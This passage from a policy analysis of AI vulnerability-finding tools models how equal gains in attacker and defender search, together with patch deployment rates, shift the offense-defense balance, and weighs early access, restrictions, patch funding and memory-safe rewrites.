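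Early access also affects code outside the program. Independent researchers earn rewards for reporting flaws. Mosk found that after the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the shift is real, early access brings more scrutiny to neglected software at no extra cost, but also more reports to maintainers who may have no time for them.

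### When more searching helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. Suppose a program contains N flaws, attackers find A of them, and defenders find D. If the two sides search independently, attackers can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that defenders don't know about. With 1,000 flaws, and 100 found by each side, attackers have 90 that they can use. If each side finds 500, attackers have 250. If each finds 900, they are back to 90, because defenders have found nearly everything.

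Equal improvements therefore help attackers until each side has found half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so each new discovery is likely to give an attacker something usable. Later, defenders have already found most of the flaws, so an attacker's discoveries are less likely to be usable. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders benefit if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which AI tools may make more common.

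They count a flaw as closed once defenders find it, not once owners install a fix. If only a share c of defenders' finds become deployed fixes, and each side finds x flaws, attackers can use

x × (1 − c × x / N)

This change makes a large difference.

| Flaws found by each side, out of 1,000 | All finds become deployed fixes | 80% do | 12% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 92 | 99 |
| 500 | 250 | 300 | 470 |
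| 900 | 90 | 252 | 803 |

At 80%, the turning point comes when each side has found 625 flaws. Below 50%, there is no turning point, and better search on both sides helps attackers however many flaws they find. The 12% column uses the share of Glasswing's open-source reports that maintainers had patched by November. That figure probably makes the outlook too bleak, because more patches will follow and attackers have to build an exploit for each flaw they use. But it suggests that a more capable public model could increase harm for years if maintainers and administrators can't keep up.

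The five measures change different parts of this calculation. Early access lets defenders find more flaws without helping attackers find more. If defenders find twice as many flaws as attackers and deploy every fix, the number of usable flaws peaks at 125 instead of 250. A restriction limits how many flaws attackers find, but it also limits defenders if it excludes too many of them. Funding for repairs and orders to patch raise c, while a memory-safe rewrite lowers N, the number of flaws to find.

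Because new code keeps adding flaws, defenders gain the long-term advantage only if they fix flaws faster than programmers create them. Memory-safe languages make this easier. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI search will eventually favor defense but that slow patching will make 2026 and 2027 difficult.

The turning point will also come at different times for different organizations. A browser maker that updates its users automatically may deploy fixes for 90% of the flaws it finds, while a hospital running the same libraries on old equipment may install fixes for only 20%. A better search tool available to everyone could then make the browser safer and the hospital less safe. Such a tool could therefore harm Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organizations even if total harm falls.
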